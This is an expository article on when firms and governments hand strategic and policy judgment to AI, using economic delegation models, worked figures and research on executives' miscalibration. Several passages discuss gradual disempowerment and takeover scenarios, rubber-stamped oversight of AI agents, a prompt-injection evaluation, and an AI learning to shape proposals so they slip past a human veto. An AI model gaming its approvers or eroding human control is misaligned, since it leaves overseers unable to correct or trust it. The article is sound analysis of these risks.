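# Delegating managerial, strategic and policy judgment to AI systems

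## What it means to hand a judgment to an AI system

Delegating managerial, strategic and policy judgment to AI means letting a system make decisions for which nobody can define a correct answer beforehand. Companies, investment funds and governments all make such decisions. When a company considers buying a competitor, for example, its directors may disagree about what the company should become, the results take years to appear, and even then no one can observe how the company would have done without the purchase. Processing invoices is different because the accounts department has already defined a correct payment. An AI system can match each bill to an order, check the amount and release the payment, and a mistake comes to light when a supplier complains. It is an open question whether an AI system must make judgments better than people do before they delegate to it, or only well enough,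 with less cost, delay or risk of blame.

### What counts as a judgment

A judgment is a decision for which no agreed rule gives the answer, and for which evidence of how good the decision was comes late, is unclear or never comes. In most judgments, the people concerned also disagree about the goal.

A bank's approval of an ordinary loan mostly fails this test, because the bank has a scoring formula, learns within a few years whether the borrower repaid, and has roughly one goal. Setting the cut-off still takes some judgment. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) presents an economic theory of this remaining judgment. Its decision-maker chooses the action x with the highest expected payoff, where u(x, θ) is the value of the action if the world is in state θ. Prediction supplies the probabilities of the states. Judgment, in the paper's narrower sense, is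 the effort of working out u. For example, a bank that cannot tell whether a card payment is fraudulent has to know how much it loses by refusing an honest customer and how much by paying a thief.

The same arithmetic works for the loan. Suppose a repaid loan earns 5, a default loses 50, and the probability of default is p. Lending is profitable when (1 − p) × 5 exceeds p × 50, which means p must be below 1/11, or about 9%. A machine can estimate p. Somebody has to choose the 5 and the 50, and the approvals then follow by calculation. Agrawal and colleagues assumed that only humans could make that choice. The assumption was reasonable at the time but no longer holds, because language models will rank values whenever a user asks.

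Deciding whether to close a plant requires judgment. No formula gives the answer, the firm never learns what the plant would have earned if it had stayed open, and shareholders, employees and the town want different things.

An interest-rate decision is a less clear-cut case of judgment because the goal, such as an inflation target, is often set by law, although how much unemployment to accept in reaching it remains open. The decision is still a judgment because there is no agreed rule for making it and its effects are hard to isolate. Economists have proposed formulas that turn inflation and output into a rate, but central bankers treat them as reference points and have not agreed on one. A change in the rate takes a year or more to work through the economy, and its effects mix with those of everything else that happens in the meantime.

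The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in an interview with the bank UBS, treated judgment differently, as assigning a value on a scale under uncertainty, which would include the loan officer's estimate of p. The distinction between "tame" and "wicked" problems in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is closer to the sense used here. Tame problems have clear boundaries and criteria of success, while wicked ones have ambiguous requirements, and each attempted solution can create new difficulties.

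### From advice to a decision nobody reviews

Most of the AI systems in question are language models, programs that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next and then train further to follow instructions. An AI agent is a language model with tools and memory that takes actions over many steps toward a goal. It might search a company's records, run a valuation and email the seller's lawyers. Economists use the word "agent" differently, to mean a party who makes decisions for another party, called the principal, as directors do for shareholders.

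An AI agent can also be an agent in the economists' sense, one that acts on someone else's behalf, and it then raises an old problem, which is that its instructions may leave much for it to decide. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform. The instruction leaves out nearly everything about how to do this, so the agent has to interpret it and use discretion. Anyone who states a goal that loosely delegates some judgment along with it.

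Delegating a judgment to an AI system means letting it settle a decision, either by giving it the power to decide or by routinely approving what it proposes. How much is delegated depends on the system's role. In an acquisition, a system that only advises might summarise the target's accounts and list the arguments, leaving the directors to form a view. Delegation begins when the system names the target and the price and drafts the resolution, and the directors sign it as a matter of routine. It goes furthest when the system makes bids itself within a budget and people learn of them from a log, if at all.

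*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) divides the same path more finely, into five levels based on what is left for the user to do: operate, collaborate, consult, approve or observe. An observer has only an activity log and an emergency off-switch. The paper mainly argues that developers choose the level and can do so independently of the system's ability. They may require a very capable agent to ask before every action, and let a weak one run alone on a narrow task. If that is right, better models do not move a decision along the path unless someone chooses to move it.

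Workplaces already differ in how much judgment they hand to AI. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), which draws on workers' own accounts, found that in healthcare AI assisted staff, who still made the final call. In finance, the AI made the decision and the worker then had to explain it. In the management cases, workers followed the AI's output as their default instruction.

When a person has to approve an AI system's actions, approval can turn into habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approved 97% of its requests for permission to act. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and partway through each session one request was changed to a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50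 or more earlier prompts. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic then made that check the default, so most of the decisions that people had been routinely approving now get no human review.

This evidence comes from a company assessing its own product, the testers were not working on their own projects, and approving a computer command is a much smaller decision than approving an acquisition. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, so people do seem to examine larger proposals more closely. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) offers a usable test of whether an approval is real: the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation. A director who has only ten minutes to read a forty-page paper does not meet these conditions.

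### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision, regardless of who signs it. Shareholders have formal authority over the board, but top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp projects from the divisions below them.

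Aghion and Tirole's model shows why a sensible principal accepts an agent's proposal even when she could overrule it. The principal and the agent face several possible projects and at first know nothing about any of them. Each puts effort into learning about them; the principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e. If the principal is informed, she picks her own favourite. If only the agent is informed, she accepts the agent's proposal, because a project chosen blindly could be disastrous and the agent's favourite is usually of some use to her too. If neither is informed, they undertake no project. The agent therefore decides with probability (1 − E) × e. For example, if E = 0.2 and e = 0.9, the agent decides 72% of the time and the principal 20%, although she could overrule the agent in every case.

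Overload and urgency both lower E. Aghion and Tirole mention directors who get involved only when the documents arrive and then have time only to accept the annual report.

An AI system that reads every contract and market study is likely to be well informed about the options (a high e). If it also produces more proposals than managers can study, they become less likely to know enough to judge them (E falls), and real authority shifts to the system without any change of title or vote to delegate. AI can also help a busy principal understand a proposal, but this helps less when the same system wrote both the proposal and the briefing on it. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies the distinction between formal and real authority to commercial AI, arguing that a system that sets the menu of options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the sign-off.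 It adds that such systems attract firms even when their accuracy is imperfect, because they save attention and search. Job titles are therefore a poor guide to who controls a decision. An AI system with a seat on a board, which a few companies have announced, may control less than the unnamed model that drafts the board's papers.

### The abilities such decisions call on

An AI system would need several abilities to handle the acquisition from beginning to end, and it could have some of them without the others.

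- Forecasting: how the target's sales will develop, whether regulators will block the deal, and how likely each outcome is.
- Weighing conflicting advice, when bankers who earn a fee on completion like the deal and the firm's own engineers doubt the technology.
- Keeping a plan over months, through negotiation, financing and the merging of two workforces, without losing track of why the firm wanted the deal.
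- Adapting to shocks, such as a rival bid. Sometimes this means dropping the plan.
- Resisting manipulation by a seller, a lobbyist or an employee with something to gain.
- Taking initiative, which means looking for a worthwhile project and proposing it before anyone asks. A system that only answers questions leaves the agenda with people.
- Choosing among values, when the options favour different groups and no further fact would settle the matter.

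Test results for one version of an ability can mislead people about another. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator that Anthropic commissioned, hid hostile instructions in material that AI agents would read. According to Anthropic, none of 720 attempts succeeded against its recent models with an automatic check switched on, and 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a comparable check. A seller's flattering sales forecast contains no hostile instruction to detect, so these results are weak evidence of how well an agent would judge such a forecast in a negotiation.

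A model can also choose fluently among values while importing someone else's priorities. Park gave two versions of a small Llama model from Meta eight business scenarios, including cost-cutting and relocating a facility, and asked each to rank five groups. Shareholders came first in 69% of answers from the version without the later training that vendors use to shape a model's behaviour, and in 28% from the version with it. Customers came first in 8% and 42%, respectively.

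Park also posed 20 two-way choices, such as whether to halt food production when contamination is legal but rising, and then added pressure from shareholders, competitors or a looming bankruptcy. Claude Haiku 4.5 switched its majority recommendation in 1 of 60 cases and GPT-5 mini in 15 of 60. These were small models answering short prompts, so the exact rates probably do not carry over to the strongest current systems. Even so, a firm that let one of these models decide on a plant closure would be using a ranking of shareholders' and workers' interests that its directors never discussed.

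### Better than human, or good enough

Views differ on when people will hand managerial, strategic and policy decisions to AI. One view, the better-than-human requirement, is that they will do so only when AI decides better than the people it replaces. The other, the good-enough requirement, is that they will do so once AI's decisions are acceptable and AI is also cheaper, faster or easier to defend.

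When companies hand acquisition decisions to AI depends on whether it must be better than the executives who now make them or only good enough. If it must be better, companies will delegate once it overtakes those executives, and halving its price won't change the date. Delegation should then come first where results show that the AI is better, and last, or never, where no one can tell a good decision from a bad one. If good enough suffices, delegation will start earlier, perhaps much earlier, and a price cut will bring the date forward. It should then appear first where managers are short of time or most afraid of blame, and it could happen even while everyone involved admits that a good executive would choose better.

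The better-than-human requirement and the good-enough view are easy to confuse. To keep them distinct, "better" has to refer only to the quality of the decision. If it also covers cost and speed, an AI that is merely good enough could count as better because it is cheaper or faster. The comparison also depends on which people the AI replaces. The owner of a small firm with no strategy staff compares the AI with their own guess, and a system well below the best executives could improve on that. Because the quality of a judgment becomes clear late or never, the better-than-human requirement has to rely on what people believe about quality, which a vendor or a run of luck can influence.

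Each view has a formal version. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), a simulation of a society that comes to depend on AI, models the pull toward delegation as γ(K − H), where K is the AI's capability and H is human capability. The pull is zero when the two are equal and grows with the AI's lead. The simulated people also forget skills as they delegate, so H falls and the gap widens even if the AI stops improving. On the other side, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) derives that humans will delegate some decisions to machines even when human input would have led to a better decision. Both results follow from modeling assumptions, not from observing how executives or officials decide what to hand over.

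### Gradual disempowerment

The standard for delegating judgment to AI matters well beyond the individual firm. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human labour and thought to run. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both influences weaken. Trouble in one system spreads to others, for instance when firms use new wealth to shape the law. Eventually, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes. A long series of ordinary replacements, each sensible to whoever made it, would be enough to cause this, even without an AI seizing power or a single leap in capability.

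How early the process could start depends on how capable AI must be before people delegate judgment to it. Kulveit and colleagues use both views without distinguishing them. In the economy, they expect AI to make "better and faster decisions" about investment, with competition forcing firms to follow. In culture, they note that people had already adopted AI widely because it was cheap and personal, though it could not always match the best human work. Hendrycks and colleagues describe managers giving way to AI through small decisions, "each justified by time saved or costs reduced", which closely matches the good-enough view. The start could also be hard to notice if, as *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts, people compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI agents working alone.

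Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that delegation alone is not disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. In their view, disempowerment is permanent only if people have no realistic way to reverse it. Formal rights are weak evidence that they could, since *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes an outcome in which people still vote and hold formal authority after actual power has moved elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make. Measuring this would require finding out who chose the options and how often the board rejected one, because signatures on board resolutions would not show it.

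## Economic models of when delegation pays

Economic models of when a boss should let a subordinate decide long predate AI systems that could take the subordinate's place. In these models, the boss weighs the subordinate's better information against the risk that the subordinate will choose what suits himself. Several of the results carry over to AI, and a few reverse.

### Keeping the right to overrule

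The principal in Aghion and Tirole's model could also give her agent formal authority, so that he decides even when she disagrees. This would increase his initiative, because an agent whose boss often overrules him has little reason to study the options. If she keeps authority, he increases his effort only until the burden of an extra unit reaches (1 − E) × b, where E is again the chance that she is informed and b is his gain from his favourite project. His effort therefore falls as she becomes more likely to be informed.

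She pays for his initiative with a loss of control. Let B be her profit from her own favourite project, α the fraction of B she expects from the agent's favourite, and e, as before, the chance that the agent is informed. Leaving aside the cost of her own effort, she expects:

- E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B if she keeps formal authority
- e × α × B + (1 − e) × E × B if she gives it away

If neither the principal nor the agent changes how hard they work, the principal's gain from keeping authority rather than delegating is e × E × (1 − α) × B, which is never negative. She benefits from delegating only if it makes the agent work harder or makes the job attractive enough for him to take.

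Neither reason obviously applies to an AI system, which needs no persuading to take the job and can study a proposal just as thoroughly when the directors may reject it. The model therefore suggests that companies gain little by giving an AI formal authority, and that delegation will mostly happen through routine approval. With the earlier values of E = 0.2 and e = 0.9, and two more invented values, B = $10 million and α = 0.8, directors who study the options and keep the right to overrule expect $7.76 million. Directors who sign whatever the AI proposes expect $7.2 million. They do better to sign if studying the options costs more than the $560,000 difference. With a better-informed AI whose preferences are closer to theirs (e = 0.99, α = 0.95), studying is worth only about $119,000.

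Aghion and Tirole also predict that a principal will delegate decisions that matter little to her and decisions on which she can trust the agent. They note that firms have traditionally kept long-term investment and union bargaining at headquarters and left purchasing and manufacturing to divisions, but they don't consider this evidence conclusive. They also describe an intermediate arrangement in which the agent acts without asking and the principal can stop him afterwards at a cost, so she steps in only when the damage exceeds that cost. An AI agent with an activity log and an off-switch works this way. The arrangement suits purchasing well enough, but it is less suited to buying a competitor, which is expensive to undo.

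### Advice from an expert with different preferences

A principal can also keep the decision and ask the agent for advice, but advice from an agent with a stake in the outcome loses detail. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that the principal does better to delegate to a better-informed agent, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's own uncertainty.

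Suppose the right budget for a new product could be anything from zero to $100 million, with every amount equally likely. The head of the division knows the right figure but always wants $10 million more. If the owner lets him set the budget, it is always $10 million too high. If he only advises, she marks his figure down, he exaggerates further, and his exact figures no longer tell her anything. In the standard model of such advice, the most he can credibly tell her is whether the right budget is above or below $30 million. She then sets $65 million or $15 million, with a root-mean-square error of $17.6 million. With no advice she would set $50 million, and the error would be about $29 million, so delegation pays until his bias reaches about $29 million.

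Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the right to overrule did no harm so long as effort stayed the same. The results differ because their informed agent proposes his favourite project, whereas an agent who expects a veto may shape his proposals to get past it. An AI system could learn to do this if its developer trained it on which proposals people had approved.

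Many large decisions, such as whether to make an acquisition, are yes-or-no choices. For these, Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, found that advice and delegation are equivalent when the principal is uninformed and the agent's bias is small. A board in that position gets the same result whether it asks an AI's opinion or lets the AI decide. In *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, however, a minister does better, over some range of disagreement, by hearing a junior official's information through a senior official with the opposite bias than by letting the junior official decide. A company might imitate this by passing one AI's advice through another with opposed instructions, though two copies of the same model may share their biases.

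Applying these models requires some idea of how far an AI's preferences are from the owner's. Park found that a vendor's training changed whose interests a model put first, which suggests that the gap can be large and that the owner may not know about it. It is also unclear whether the usual ways of controlling agents would work on AI. *Governing AI Agents* argues that lawyers and economists developed them with humans in mind, and that even establishing what an AI agent "believes" is difficult.

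### What happens to human effort

Athey, Bryan and Gans applied this kind of theory to AI directly in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Their main concern was the human's effort. People who hold authority over a decision work harder to inform themselves, so a firm may want to leave a human in charge even when the AI would decide better. Miller (2020), in an account of the model for Stanford's business school, lists the four arrangements it distinguishes:

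| Arrangement | Who has authority | What the human does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replacement | AI | Nothing, because the AI is reliable enough alone |
| Unreliable | AI | Catches and corrects the AI's errors |
| Augmentation | Human | Decides with the help of a good AI |
| Antagonistic | Human | Works harder because the AI favours options the human dislikes |

A hiring manager who likes to recruit people similar to himself has no reason to read the applications if the AI already picks such people. In the antagonistic case, the AI picks others, so he has to read all the applications to argue for his candidate. The firm gets his effort but also his bias, because he still makes the decision.

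A better AI can leave the firm worse off if it weakens a manager's incentive to check its work. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and a manager who reads the files catches half of its errors. She gets a $5,000 bonus for each error she catches, and she values the effort of reading a file at $400. Reading a file earns her $500 on average, so she reads them, and together they are right 90% of the time. If the vendor then improves the AI to 88%, reading a file earns her only $300, so she stops, and the firm's decisions are right only 88% of the time. A larger bonus could restore her effort, but only if the firm can tell when she has caught an error, which is often impossible for matters of judgment.

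### A worked example of the threshold

These models are mostly about information and incentives, but the choice between the better-than-human and good-enough requirements also depends on the size of the decision. In an invented example, a human executive makes the right choice 60% of the time and costs $400,000 in fees and delay, while an AI makes the right choice 57% of the time and costs $5,000. If a right choice is worth V more than a wrong one, using the AI saves $395,000 but loses 0.03 × V on average through worse decisions, so it pays while V is below $395,000/0.03, or about $13.2 million. If V is $100 million, the average loss from worse decisions is $3 million, and delegating leaves the owner $2.605 million worse off on average.

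Making the AI free would raise the threshold only to $13.3 million, because the AI already costs almost nothing. Raising its accuracy from 57% to 59% would triple the threshold to $39.5 million, and a fall in the human's accuracy from 60% to 58% would have the same effect. Once the two are equally accurate, using the AI pays at any stakes. An owner who follows this arithmetic therefore accepts a good-enough AI for small decisions, but for very large ones wants an AI that is nearly as accurate as the human or better.

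Owners of large companies rarely make these choices themselves. Suppose a manager decides whether to delegate the $100 million decision, and bears 1% of the owner's loss from delegating, or $26,050, through shares or a bonus. If the decision fails, the manager also takes blame worth $200,000 after deciding alone, but only $100,000 after following the AI. The expected penalty is 0.40 × $200,000 = $80,000 for deciding alone and 0.43 × $100,000 = $43,000 for following the AI. The manager therefore delegates against the owner's interest, because the $37,000 reduction in expected blame exceeds the $26,050 loss.

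| Stakes | Owner's gain from delegating | Manager's gain from delegating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $5 million | $245,000 | $39,450 |
| $50 million | −$1,105,000 | $25,950 |
| $100 million | −$2,605,000 | $10,950 |
| $200 million | −$5,605,000 | −$19,050 |

The manager keeps delegating until the stakes reach about $136.5 million, ten times the owner's limit. At stakes of $100 million, a manager who bore more than about 1.4% of the loss would refuse to delegate, so managers who own a large share of their firm should be less likely to delegate beyond the owner's limit.

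The result depends heavily on the assumption that following an AI halves the penalty, which experiments on blame could test. If the penalty after following the AI were above about $125,000, the manager would keep the $100 million decision. If it were $250,000, because the board thought it reckless to leave such decisions to a machine, expected blame would rise to $107,500. Fear of blame, which can also encourage delegation, would then lead the manager to keep even a $1 million decision, although delegating it would gain the owner $365,000.

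### Failing in company

Older research explains why a manager's penalty might depend on what others do. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers may copy one another's investments and ignore what they privately know. This wastes information, but it can be rational for a manager who cares about reputation.

In their model, two managers decide one after the other whether to invest. Some managers are smart and receive useful private signals, others receive noise, and none of them knows which kind they are. Employers judge them by what they chose and how it turned out. Suppose a project has a 55% chance of being good, in which case it earns $10 million, and otherwise it loses $20 million. A manager's signal is right 70% of the time, averaged across both kinds of manager. The first manager sees a good signal and sensibly invests. The second sees a bad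 one. The two signals cancel out, so the chance that the project is good returns to 55%, and investing loses $3.5 million on average. The second manager invests anyway, because the project is still more likely to be good than bad, so investing will more often make the manager look smart.

Scharfstein and Stein thought that managers would herd only if smart managers made the same mistakes at the same time, so that a shared error looked like bad luck. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on the paper, showed that, except in a special case, herding arises even without shared mistakes, which only strengthen it. If many companies consult the same AI model, their errors will probably coincide, which makes following it safer for each manager. But managers may follow the AI to protect their reputations even if its errors are unrelated to anyone else's.

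In *The general theory of employment, interest and money* (1936), Keynes made this point about investors who go against the crowd: "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". A manager who fails with an AI fails conventionally only if using one is already common. Early adopters might therefore face a larger penalty for failure than if they had decided alone. The penalty falls as more firms delegate, and once it drops below the manager's limit ($125,000 in the example), many managers could switch within a short time even though the AI has not improved.

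### The competition argument

A board could resist all this by paying its managers differently or forbidding them to delegate. The reply is that competition would punish it. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind those that cede control, possibly until they can no longer compete. Their argument needs four premises:

1. AI makes decisions more cheaply or faster than people.
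2. Rivals therefore hand their decisions to it.
3. Companies that refuse lose business and investment.
4. Nobody can coordinate a halt.

The premise that AI is cheaper is the easiest to accept. Kulveit and colleagues observe that a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, while a human expert takes years to train. Speed helps less with judgments than with routine work, because a buyer that decides in an hour may still wait months for regulators and lenders. Someone also has to check the AI's work or bear the consequences of not checking it.

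Price is not the only factor in whether rivals adopt the AI. In Athey, Bryan and Gans's model, a firm can profit by keeping humans in charge even when the AI is better, and Aghion and Tirole's work suggests the firm would delegate its most important decisions last. Kulveit and colleagues add that adoption could reinforce itself, because firms and workers who expect AI to take over a task stop investing in the human skill, which makes the human alternative worse. In the worked example, that decline alone would triple the highest stakes at which using the AI is profitable.

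For strategic decisions, the weakest of the four claims is that companies that refuse to delegate will lose. A company that makes ten of the example's decisions a year saves $3.95 million by delegating them. For a company with $1 billion in sales, that is about 0.4% of sales, which is unlikely to drive a rival out of business. One mistaken decision that costs $100 million cancels 25 years of such savings. If delegation raises the yearly chance of such a mistake by more than about four percentage points, the company loses money on average, and its cautious rivals should outlast it.

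But they might not look like winners for some time. Suppose delegation saves a company nearly $4 million a year but raises the yearly chance of a $100 million mistake by ten points. Companies that delegate then lose about $6 million a year on average, yet after five years 59% of them have avoided any extra mistake of this kind and have saved nearly $20 million each. Investors who compare five-year results could easily conclude that delegation works. Companies lose ground to competitors for bad judgment only once the results arrive, and until then those that took the larger risk can come out ahead. Governments face even less competitive pressure, since a ministry doesn't go bankrupt when its decisions are slow.

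A state could try to impose a halt, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that it would hold once firms use their new wealth to shape the law. Hendrycks and colleagues think voluntary pauses by industry cannot stop the race between states to build powerful AI, but that states can restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any project that seeks dominance. Such threats target large, visible projects and would hardly constrain a board that approves whatever its software recommends. Ordinary law might constrain such a board, at least within one country, by requiring human directors to decide.

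*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* simulates a more pessimistic case, in which institutions treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck and remove it. In the simulation, human capacity to govern declines beyond recovery within 15 to 20 years. Safeguards such as procedures for contesting AI decisions delay this to between 25 and 35 years. These figures follow from the equations and settings chosen for the simulation, and nobody has observed an institution going through this process.

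Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to gradual scenarios of this kind, including Kulveit and colleagues'. He argues that they include the feedback that speeds up disempowerment but leave out the feedback that would slow it. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, as English textile workers did when they broke power looms in 1811 and 1812. The professionals whom AI threatens today may be better placed to organise than those workers were. Institutions also differ, so the European Union, China and the United States will probably adopt AI at different speeds and in different ways. Jedlička thinks the whole world is less likely to follow a single path to disempowerment than to see different paths in different places.

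The objection weakens the claim that nobody could stop the process, which Kulveit and colleagues support mainly by describing how pressures reinforce each other. But the historical cases are less encouraging than Jedlička needs them to be. He concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived and that current protests are too small to halt AI's spread. Some delegation may also provoke no resistance. Layoffs leave people angry and with a clear grievance, but when directors sign recommendations they no longer read, everybody keeps their job, so there may be no one to start a protest.

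### The numbers the models need

If the two accuracies in the worked example were swapped, so that the AI was right 60% of the time and the human 57%, the owner should delegate at any stakes. The decision can therefore depend on a gap of three percentage points, but someone has to measure that gap, along with the penalties managers expect and how far an AI's preferences differ from an owner's. Little of this work exists. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), which extends Aghion and Tirole's model to pairs of humans and AI systems, treats the allocation of authority as the main constraint on redesigning work around AI, yet found only nine pieces of direct evidence about it.

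A company could try to learn how reliable an AI is as it delegates. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a policy that starts with an estimate of the AI's reliability, revises it by Bayesian learning as results come in, and adjusts the AI's authority accordingly. This should work well for frequent decisions such as loans or stock orders. It is impractical for acquisitions, because distinguishing a 57% success rate from a 60% one with ordinary statistical confidence takes roughly 4,000 scored decisions from the human and as many from the AI, which is more acquisitions than any company makes.

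## How good human executives, investors and officials are

A few percentage points of accuracy can determine whether delegation is worthwhile, so the human's accuracy matters as much as the AI's. Researchers have measured human accuracy fairly well for forecasts and for judgments that many people make about similar cases. For single large decisions, such as an acquisition, researchers usually know only what an executive did and how the company fared afterwards.

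### Noise

People with the same training and the same file often reach different conclusions. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein distinguish two kinds of error. Bias is the tendency of a set of judgments to err, on average, in one direction. Noise is unwanted scatter among judgments of the same case. An organisation can measure its noise by having many of its staff judge the same cases independently, which the book calls a noise audit.

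*How noisy is your company?* (strategy+business, 2021) describes an audit of an insurance company, where the median difference was 55% between two underwriters setting a premium for the same policy and 43% between two claims adjusters deciding a payout. The difference is a percentage of the pair's average, so quotes of $14,500 and $25,500 are 55% apart. Whatever the right premium is, at least one of those quotes is off by $5,500 or more. When 828 senior executives in various industries were asked how much variation they expected in expert judgments, their median answer was 10%. Kahneman told Frueh (2022), in *Try to design an approach to making a judgment*, that the insurer had been completely unaware of the problem. In *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony told Sperling-Magro and Fusaro about a similar problem at an investment firm. Its analysts valued the same company from the same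 accounts, supposedly by the same method, and any two of them differed by 44% on average.

Bias and noise add up in a simple way if each error is squared before averaging:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Noise here is the standard deviation of the judgments. Suppose a person's estimates are 5 too high on average, with noise of 15, and a model's are 10 too high on average, with noise of 5.

| Who judges | Bias | Noise | Mean squared error |
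| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One person | 5 | 15 | 250 |
| The model | 10 | 5 | 125 |
| Average of nine people, independent errors | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| Average of nine people, errors correlated at 0.5 | 5 | 11.2 | 150 |

The model's estimate is more accurate than the single person's, despite having twice the bias. The average of nine people's estimates is more accurate than the model's if their errors are independent, because averaging divides the square of their noise by nine. If the noise in any two people's estimates has a correlation of 0.5, much of it remains after averaging, and the model is again more accurate. Averaging nine answers from the model would only lower its score to about 103, because its bias remains.

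Most boards probably resemble the nine people with correlated errors. In Sibony's example, colleagues are estimating next year's inflation, and if the boss speaks first, the others drift towards her figure. A company that wants to benefit from nine people's judgment has to collect their opinions in writing before the meeting, which takes more of its executives' time than asking one of them.

Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) argue in *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory* that not all this scatter is error. They object that much of what the book counts as noise consists of stable differences in what people think important, which often reflect honest differences of opinion. The objection is weak for insurance premiums, where the company wants one price for one risk, but strong for a plant closure. If one director gives more weight to jobs and another to profit, an audit would find scatter,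 but removing it would mean choosing between their priorities. The identity also requires a correct answer, which judgments of this kind lack, so a company can measure their noise but not their bias.

Kahneman told Frueh that algorithms are free of noise because they give the same answer when asked twice. This is true of fixed formulas, but *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a law journal review of the book, argues that it is not automatically true of systems that learn from examples. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so they can give different answers to the same question, and a small change in the question's wording can also change the answer. AI systems need noise audits as much as underwriters do, although an AI system's owner can run one in an afternoon.

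### Executives

Chief financial officers have provided the largest body of evidence on executives' calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Every quarter, Duke University asks them to forecast the return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, over the next year. They also give a low figure that they think the return has a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that they think it has a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. If they were well calibrated, the return would fall between the two figures 80% of the time. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) found that it did so for 36.3% of more than 13,300 forecasts made from 2001 to 2011. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, about a third of the width needed to match actual returns.

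Usually only 5% to 8% of the executives contacted replied. The 13,300 forecasts cover only 40 overlapping one-year periods, some of which include the 2008 crash, so a few surprises could have caused thousands of misses. But even in the calmest quarters, actual returns fell within the executives' ranges only 59% of the time. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) found a lower success rate, 24.0%, in the surveys after mid-2011. The executives' forecasts had almost no bias. They predicted an average return of 5.0%, which matched the actual average. But their ranges were too narrow, and experience barely helped. After a miss they widened their next range by about 2 percentage points, and by a ninth miss they had stopped widening it. Copying the range from a table of past returns would have made their forecasts far better calibrated.

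Ben-David and colleagues found that the CFOs who gave the narrowest ranges when predicting the stock market also gave ranges that were too narrow for their own firms' projects. This matters because predicting the market is not a CFO's job, and CFOs might know their own companies better. The overconfident CFOs' firms invested and borrowed more, but the data cannot establish that overconfidence was the cause.

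Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate measured chief executives' overconfidence by how they handled their stock options, rather than by surveys. A chief executive's wealth and career already depend heavily on the company, so it is usually prudent to cash in options once they are worth a good deal. Malmendier and Tate classed executives who kept holding such options as overconfident. In *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2008), which covers large American companies from 1980 to 1994, the odds of making an acquisition were 65% higher under an overconfident chief executive. When these executives announced a deal, the buyer's shares fell by 0.90% on average, compared with 0.12% for other chief executives. The price reaction is only investors' first guess about the deal, but it suggests that the executives most eager to make acquisitions are not the best at choosing them.

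Companies may select for overconfidence. Ben-David and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Goel and Thakor that overconfident managers take large risks and so either reach the top or get fired, while more cautious managers end up in the middle. If so, a board that compares an AI with its chief executive is comparing it with someone who got the job partly through luck.

Researchers have long disputed how much of a company's results is due to luck. Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar, in *Managing with Style* (2003), followed executives who moved from one large firm to another and found that they kept their habits in investing, borrowing and acquiring. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce later looked at companies whose chief executive left for outside reasons, such as death or illness, and found no unusual change in policy afterwards. Boards may therefore hire executives whose style suits a change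 they already want.

Other researchers estimate how much of the variation in company performance is associated with who is in charge. Luck alone can produce such an association. If profits varied from year to year purely by chance and every chief executive served five years, some would still have better averages than others, and a simple calculation would attribute about 20% of the variation to chief executives. Markus Fitza made this criticism using data from the 1,500 largest American firms between 1993 and 2012, according to Carrier Management (2015). Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO effect is significant and much larger than chance*, replied that Fitza's method overstated the role of chance. They used multilevel models, which discount averages based on only a few years. Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, answered that the effect is still mostly chance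 under more realistic assumptions about chance. For example, a slump in demand can last for most of a chief executive's term and look just like bad leadership.

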